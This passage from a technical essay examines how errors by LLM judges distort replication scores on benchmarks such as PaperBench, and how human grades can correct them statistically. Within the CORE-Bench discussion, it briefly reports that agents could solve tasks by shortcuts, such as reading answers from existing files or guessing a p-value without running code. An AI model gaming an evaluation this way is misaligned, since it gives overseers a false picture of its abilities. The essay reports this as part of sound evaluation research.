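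An agentic judge avoids most of the repetition by reading the paper once and opening only the files it needs. Lin and colleagues calculated that an agent's work on one of their research tasks cost $2.17 on average with GPT-6.1-Sol and $5.69 with Claude Opus 5.5, at November 2026 prices. A grading session of similar length would cost a few dollars. But one session could hardly check 416 leaves as carefully as 416 separate calls.

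The cost of grading each submission matters most in training. Each update of Faraday used 240 gradings, which would have cost almost $16,000 at $66 each, and training ran for hundreds of updates.

### Cheaper grading and what it loses

Switching the judge from o1 to the smaller o3-mini saved $764 per submission with almost no loss of accuracy. Switching again to GPT-4o-mini would have saved only another $58 and made the judge much less accurate. Between these extremes, price predicted accuracy poorly, since GPT-4o cost almost twice as much as o3-mini and graded less accurately. A developer therefore has to test cheap judges against expert grades on the material the judges will grade.

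**Grading only the code.** Grading a submission costs about $10 on PaperBench Code-Dev, 85% less than on the full PaperBench. Code Development leaves make up 44% of all leaves, so removing the others would save only 56% if every leaf cost the same to grade. The other leaves presumably cost more because their prompts include the log of the run. Code-Dev also needs no GPU, and Starace and colleagues expect that agents could work for half as long, which would halve the $8,000 cost of running o1 on all 20 papers.

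The loss is that nobody checks whether the code works. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's scores:

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

The line predicts a full score of 24.5% from o1's average code-only score of 43.4%, almost exactly what o1 achieved. It is a poor guide to individual results, because the correlation of 0.48 means that code-only scores account for only about 23% of the variance in full scores. Some of the rest may arise because o1's scores on the same paper often differed widely between attempts. The line may also no longer hold. Lin and colleagues cite a code-only score of 93.0% that Qwen reports for Qwen3.8-Max, far above the scores on which the line is based. At that level, the code-only variant has little room left to distinguish better agents, and it leaves open whether their code runs and reproduces the results.

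**Merging requirements.** Starace and colleagues merged the lower levels of one submission's rubric, a method they call pruning. This cut the cost of grading to a tenth and barely changed the average replication score over three gradings. The same saving would cut the average cost of grading to about $7.

One submission yields only one total, and a total can be right because errors cancel. Pruning also removes the judge's verdicts on individual leaves, so an expert cannot see which requirement it got wrong. The judge must also decide how much each part of a branch matters, unless the merged text includes the weights that the rubric's designers chose. A stronger judge might avoid the failures that Starace and colleagues saw in other cases, and the savings from pruning would help to pay for one. At a tenth of its full cost, o1 would have cost $83 per submission.

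A judge can also read the material once and give a separate verdict on each of several leaf requirements. With five leaves per call, SimpleJudge would read about 10 million tokens instead of 50 million, and the cost with o3-mini would fall from about $64 to about $20. The rubric's weights would stay the same.

Tests from outside replication suggest that grading several requirements in one call makes the verdicts worse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested this with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench's items. On research reports, accuracy changed little, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. On transcripts of coding agents, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points of balanced accuracy. The subset is small, so the exact losses are uncertain, but all six judges are unlikely to have done worse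 by chance. The study attributes the difference between reports and transcripts to the way evidence in coding transcripts is scattered over many edits, failures and repairs.

SimpleJudge's prompts are more than twice as long as these transcripts, so a replication judge could lose at least as much. Grouping leaves that concern the same files might reduce the loss, but the study did not test that. It also left out the three judges that did best on coding, which might be better at grading several requirements at once.

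In majority voting, the judge grades each leaf several times and the most common verdict counts. With o3-mini, three votes would cost about $200 per submission and five would cost $330, both well below the cost of one grading by o1. In RuVerBench, voting raised accuracy on both kinds of work, with a larger gain on coding, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first three to five votes.

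The gain levels off because voting removes only random mistakes. If a judge gives the right verdict on a leaf with probability q, and its runs are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

Voting raises accuracy to 90% on a leaf that the judge gets right 80% of the time, but lowers it to 35% on a leaf that the judge gets right only 40% of the time. More votes make the result more likely to match the judge's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

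Repeated grading can therefore show in advance whether voting is worth paying for. The judge in *SWE Atlas* changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of items, so voting could have corrected very few verdicts. For a judge that consistent, a second model would be a better use of the money. The leading judges in RuVerBench made fairly different mistakes, and a leaf on which two models disagree is a good one for an expert to check.

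## How judge errors change the replication score

A judge's wrong verdicts usually raise or lower a replication score and also shrink the score differences between agents. The size of both effects depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on how much of the paper the agent actually reproduced.

### From error rates to a score

Suppose a submission truly meets a share θ of its requirements, counted by weight. The judge passes a share of these equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly passes a share of the unmet requirements equal to one minus its specificity. On average:

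measured score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every requirement, regardless of the requirement's weight, its type or the agent that did the work. Real judges' error rates vary, but the simple case shows how errors distort the score.

For example, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 would give a submission that deserves 20% a score of 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 30.2%, and one that deserves 40% a score of 43.4%. The 20-point gap between them shrinks to 13.2 points. The table also includes a harsh judge, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98.

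| True score | Judge with 0.83 and 0.83 | Harsh judge with 0.75 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 30.2% | 16.6% |
| 40% | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| 60% | 56.6% | 45.8% |
| 80% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 83.0% | 75.0% |

For both judges, the measured gap between two scores equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.66 for the first judge and 0.73 for the harsh one. The harsh judge therefore preserves more of the gap between true scores of 20% and 40% (14.6 of the 20 points), even though its error on the higher score is larger.

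Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the two kinds of error balance:

θ* = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The judge overstates the score when the true score is below θ* and understates it when the true score is above θ*. For the first judge θ* is 50%, and for the harsh judge it is 7.4%. Progress therefore looks slower than it is. If agents' true score improved from 20% to 80%, the first judge's score would rise by about 40 points instead of 60. Switching judges between tests can hide progress almost completely. If the first judge graded an old agent with a true score of 20% and the harsh judge graded a new agent with a true score of 40%, their measured scores would differ by one point.

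### What a low score rules out

A measured score also limits how lenient the judge can have been. By the formula, the score is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity and its false-pass rate, so it lies between the two. If the judge passes met requirements at least as often as unmet ones, its false-pass rate cannot exceed the score.

In PaperBench, o3-mini's replication attempts scored 2.6% on average. The judge, also built on o3-mini, can therefore have wrongly passed at most 2.6% of the unmet requirements in those attempts, by weight. In 14 of the 60 attempts, the score was zero to three decimal places, so the judge passed practically nothing.

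JudgeEval's error rates do not fit these scores. If the judge's errors on JudgeEval were evenly split, its false-pass rate was about 17%. Reversing the formula with that rate gives impossible true scores of −22% for o3-mini and −6% for o1, which scored 13.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% would become 6%, which is possible, but there is no reason to trust the correction when it fails for other agents.

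The limit applies only to wrong passes, not to missed successes. If the judge made no wrong passes, o3-mini's true score would be 3.1% at a sensitivity of 0.83 and 5.2% at a sensitivity of 0.50. For weak agents, these differences are small in absolute terms. For Claude, the same reasoning allows a false-pass rate of up to 21%, which is too loose to be very useful.

### Most of the credit came from the least reliable verdicts

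Claude scored 35.4% on Code Development requirements, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. Starace and colleagues do not report the total weight of each type, but the overall score of 21.0% implies that Code Development carries about 58%, if its share is similar across papers. On that estimate, Code Development, which the judge grades by reading code without running it, supplied between 96% and 99% of Claude's credit. The judge agreed least with experts on this type of requirement in JudgeEval, with an F1 score of 0.72.

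An error of ten points on Code Development would therefore change Claude's replication score by about six points. The next table shows how far the true Code Development score could be from the measured 35.4% under hypothetical error rates.

| Sensitivity on code | False-pass rate on code | True score behind a measured 35.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 28% | 17% |
| 0.72 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.72 | 5% | 45% |
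| 0.90 | 5% | 36% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic about Claude. The same judge gave o3-mini 5.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.0% on Code Development, so its false-pass rate on their code was at most about 5%. But Claude wrote more plausible code, and a judge has more chances to be wrong about plausible code than about missing code. The false-pass rate on Claude's submissions could be anywhere between about 5% and the first row's rate, and experts would have to grade some of that code to narrow the range.

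### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

The formula gives the average measured score, and individual scores vary around it. If the first judge grades 400 equally weighted leaves, makes its mistakes independently, and the true score is 20%, the measured score will typically fall within 1.9 points of 30.2%. The random errors largely cancel, but the measured score is still 10.2 points too high on average, because the judge has four times as many unmet requirements to pass wrongly as met requirements to fail wrongly.

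Unequal weights make the scatter larger. If leaf i carries a share wᵢ of the final score, independent errors scatter the total as if the rubric had this many equal leaves:

effective number of leaves = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … )

If ten of the 400 leaves together carry half the weight, the effective number of leaves falls to 39 and the typical scatter rises from 1.9 points to 6.0. Averaging over 20 papers would reduce the scatter to 1.3 points.

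Whether averaging helps depends on what the judge's mistakes have in common.

| What the mistakes share | Example | What reduces their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge overlooks one line in one file | More leaves |
| One attempt | The judge misreads how a repository is organised | More attempts |
| One paper | The judge misunderstands an ambiguous requirement | More papers |
| The judge itself | The judge accepts any training loop without checking the loss | A different judge, or human grades |

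If the habit in the last row added five points to every submission's score, the average over 60 attempts would still be five points too high.

PaperBench reports a score of 21.0% for Claude, with a standard error of 0.8, and 13.2% for o1, with a standard error of 0.3. Each agent attempted every paper three times, and the judge graded each attempt afresh, so the standard errors reflect both variation in the agents' work and the judge's random inconsistency. They do not reflect consistent bias in the judge, and would be the same if it added five points to every score.

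Some of the published standard errors look too small, even as measures of variation between runs. In the appendix, o1's three runs averaged 15.0%, 11.5% and 13.3%, which implies a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points, compared with the published 0.3. Claude's results in the appendix average 19.8%, although its headline score is 21.0%. The published standard errors also don't account for the choice of the 20 papers. Claude's average ranged from 5.4% on one paper to 41.4% on another, so its score has a standard error of about 2.0 points as an estimate of how it would do on similar papers.

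### When rankings survive

If a judge's error rates are the same for every agent and its J is above zero, the agents' average measured scores stay in the right order. Agents with similar scores become harder to rank, because the judge's errors shrink the gaps between their averages but leave most of the random variation in the agents' own work.

If a judge's error rates differ between two agents, the worse agent can score higher. Suppose agent A's true replication score is 30% and agent B's is 25%. A's code is hard to follow, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-pass rate of 2% on it. B writes tidy code with confident documentation, which raises the two rates to 90% and 6%. The judge then gives A 25.4% and B 27.0%.

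PaperBench ranks Claude first and o1 second, but that order could be wrong if the judge wrongly passed more of Claude's requirements than o1's. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.83 on both agents and never wrongly passed any of o1's requirements, its false-pass rate on Claude's would have to exceed 9% for o1 to deserve first place. That is possible, but it would be a large difference between two agents at the same task. The order of the bottom three, GPT-4o at 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 3.2% and o3-mini at 2.6%, is far less certain because a difference of 1.5 points in false-pass rates could explain the entire gap.

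The comparison between people and agents needs similar caution. On the three of the four human-attempted papers where the best human attempt continued past 24 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. If the judge had the same error rates for both, the true human lead would be larger than 14.8 points. But that assumption is more doubtful here than between two agents, because researchers and agents may organise and document their code differently.

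*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) tested 30 judges, which combined six grading methods with five language models. Each judge graded 931 attempts by agents that operate phone apps, and the researchers compared the resulting success rates with human labels. The choice of judge shifted agents by up to 13 places out of 24. Because these agents were not replicating papers, the study is only a comparison.

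Those 13 places are a less dramatic change than they sound. The 24 "agents" are four models, each counted separately on six benchmarks, with 19 to 67 attempts apiece. Seven of the 24 have true success rates between 49% and 54%. For an agent with 20 attempts, one wrong verdict changes the success rate by five points, which is enough to move it past the whole group.

The results for individual judges are more informative. In the table, the rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the agents matches the human ranking, and the last column gives the average error in an agent's success rate.

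| Grading method and model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation | Error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 88.6% | 91.7% | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

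The last two judges have almost the same accuracy and J (about 0.6). The Qwen judge wrongly passes about 40% of failed attempts, while the Claude judge wrongly fails a third of successful ones. If each judge's error rates had been the same for every agent, the two should have ranked the agents about equally well. The Qwen judge ranked them much better, so the Claude judge's mistakes probably fell more heavily on some agents than on others. This may be because the AndroidArena method works mainly from text descriptions of the screen, which some attempts lacked.

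Across all 30 judges, F1 best predicted a correct ranking (correlation 0.90), and balanced accuracy best predicted accurate success rates. Precision predicted neither. F1 works well here partly because about half of the attempts succeeded, which was not true of early replication attempts.

The study also trained a phone agent on rewards from different judges. Two of the judges were equally accurate, at 88.8%, but one had a precision of 94% and the other 80%. The agent's best success rate was 42.6% with the more precise judge and 39.9% with the other. This fits the idea that wrongly passing an attempt does more harm in training than wrongly failing one. But the two trained agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the evidence is weak.

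### The same problem without a language-model judge

Fixed grading scripts distort scores too. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the results, and a script compares its answers with stored ones. The task is easier than replication from scratch, and no language model does the grading, but the regrading of one agent's answers shows how the error formula works on real data.

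In December 2025, the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* listed Claude Opus 4.5, running in the coding tool Claude Code, at 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people checked its answers. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's team found grading faults in eight of the 45 tasks and marked the agent's answers to all eight as correct. They removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. The grading script accepted only numbers within a range based on three earlier runs, so when those runs gave identical results, it rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. It also rejected valid readings of ambiguous questions.

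The two percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44, so one of the eight answers had presumably passed already. The script had marked seven of the 42 correct answers as failures, so its sensitivity was 0.83.

These faults had attracted little attention when the best agents scored around 20%, partly because, under the formula, they have less effect on low scores. A script that fails a sixth of correct answers lowers the score of an agent that deserves 24% by only four points, but lowers the score of one that deserves 95% by about 16. Better agents also found valid methods that the benchmark's designers had not expected. Wrong failures could likewise become the larger problem for replication judges as agents improve.

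The December regrading mostly rechecked answers that the script had rejected, which can only raise a score. Later work found errors in both directions. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined records of the agents' work and found 15 tasks with errors, including wrong stored answers and impossible questions, and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. In examples from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the script rejected "light blue" when the stored answer was "blue", and agents could sometimes guess that a p-value was "<0.05" without running anything. On a repaired version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%, between its two earlier scores, although ten of the 39 tasks were new.

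Scripts can also be far too lenient. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that four maintainers of the software had reviewed 296 of the agents' patches. Scores based on the automated tests were about 24 points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions. Part of the gap arose because the maintainers also rejected working code for poor style.

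METR also adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers, who approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points. A study of a replication judge could adjust for inconsistent experts in a similar way if some submissions had a known correct grade.

### Correcting a score with human grades

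If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true score:

corrected score = (measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a sample that both the judge and human experts have graded.

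Prediction-powered inference uses the same sample more directly. It takes the judge's average over all the work and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades in the sample:

corrected score = judge's average on everything + average of (human grade − judge's grade) in the sample

A refined version, PPI++, takes the human average in the sample and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average on everything and its average in the sample. It sets λ according to how well the judge's grades predict the human ones. If they don't predict them at all, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades.

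An invented example shows how the methods compare. A judge grades 8,000 equally weighted leaves from one agent's submissions and passes 30.2% of them. Experts grade a random 200 and find that 40 are met and 160 unmet. The judge had passed 33 of the 40 and failed 133 of the 160, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.825 and its specificity 0.831. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is:

(0.302 + 0.831 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.831 − 1) = 20.3%

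The interval has to include uncertainty from three sources, namely the judge's pass rate p over n leaves, its specificity b, estimated from m₀ unmet leaves, and its sensitivity a, estimated from m₁ met leaves. Lee and colleagues use this variance, in which θ is the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

With the numbers above, the variance is (0.000026 + 0.000557 + 0.000149) / 0.656² = 0.0017. The standard error is its square root, 4.1 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give an interval from 12.2% to 28.4%. The small-sample adjustment recommended by Lee and colleagues widens the interval to between 12.0% and 28.7%.

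About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because most leaves are unmet and a small error in the false-pass rate affects all of them. Having the judge grade more leaves would hardly reduce the uncertainty, since the first of the three terms is already tiny.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 30.2% | 29.2% to 31.2% |
| 200 human grades alone | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
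| Rogan–Gladen | 20.3% | 12.0% to 28.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.2% | 14.6% to 25.8% |
| PPI++ | 20.1% | 15.5% to 24.7% |

The uncorrected judge gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is around the wrong score. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true score, while intervals corrected with their method contained it about 95% of the time.

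The table also shows that the judge adds little once experts have graded 200 leaves, because the Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from human grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than the same number of human grades used alone. When both are 0.90, the estimate is more precise for true scores between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

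PPI++ does better, with an interval about 17% narrower than one from human grades alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found similar gains when testing a software library for such corrections outside paper replication. Its judge was wrong by about 13 points on average, yet the corrected intervals were valid and 16% to 20% narrower than those from human grades alone. A judge of this quality therefore reduces the human grading needed by about a third for a researcher who only wants one agent's average score. The judge's verdicts are more useful for comparing individual submissions, which a small human sample cannot cover.

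### Which submissions the experts should grade

Reusing JudgeEval's labels would be much cheaper than grading new submissions. However, they can't be used for prediction-powered inference, which requires a sample from the same population as the work under test, because JudgeEval's attempts met far more requirements than the agents' did. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays accurate even when the share of met requirements changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

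PaperBench's low scores suggest that the judge's error rates on JudgeEval do not carry over to them, since correcting for an even split of errors on JudgeEval produced negative scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two models can also badly distort a comparison between them. Its test used exam questions rather than replication attempts. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge built on Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

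The correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++, with separate samples for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The shared correction can create a false gap even when J is similar for both models. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. In a replication benchmark, experts should therefore grade some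 of every agent's submissions.

They should also spread their work over many papers. The calculations above treat the 200 human grades as independent, but grades from the same paper are not. If they have a correlation of r, and experts grade k leaves per paper, the same correction as for panels of judges gives the number of independent grades that the sample is worth:

200 / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an invented correlation of 0.2, 40 leaves from each of five papers give as much information as 23 independent grades, and ten leaves from each of 20 papers give as much as 71. The PPI++ interval in the table would widen from plus or minus 4.6 points to about 14 with five papers and about eight with 20. These figures apply to claims about how an agent would do on similar papers. For a claim about only PaperBench's own 20 papers, grading some leaves from every paper removes most of the problem, because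 the researchers don't have to guess the bias on any ungraded paper.

Researchers can calculate such an interval without a value for r by using a bootstrap. They draw 20 papers at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the attempts, judge verdicts and human grades for each paper drawn. They recalculate the corrected score, repeat the procedure a few thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The mobile-agent study resampled whole tasks in this way. Drawing individual leaves instead would treat the shared mistakes as independent and make the interval too narrow. In a comparison of two agents, each draw should include both agents' attempts at a paper, since a hard paper lowers both scores.

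A uniform random sample of leaves estimates the share of leaves that a submission meets, which can differ greatly from its replication score because the rubric weights leaves unequally. One remedy is to sample leaves with probability proportional to their share of the final score, so that a leaf worth 2% is twenty times as likely to be chosen as one worth 0.1%. The simple averages above then estimate the replication score.

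PaperBench estimates that an expert should need at most 15 minutes to grade a leaf, and it assumes a rate of $100 an hour. At 15 minutes each, 200 grades would take 50 hours and cost $5,000. That is about an eighth of the cost of grading all the published runs with o3-mini, but it would cover only one agent. The estimate assumes that the expert already knows the paper. Experts need time to learn each new paper and repository, so grading ten leaves from each of 20 papers would cost more than grading 40 leaves from each of five.
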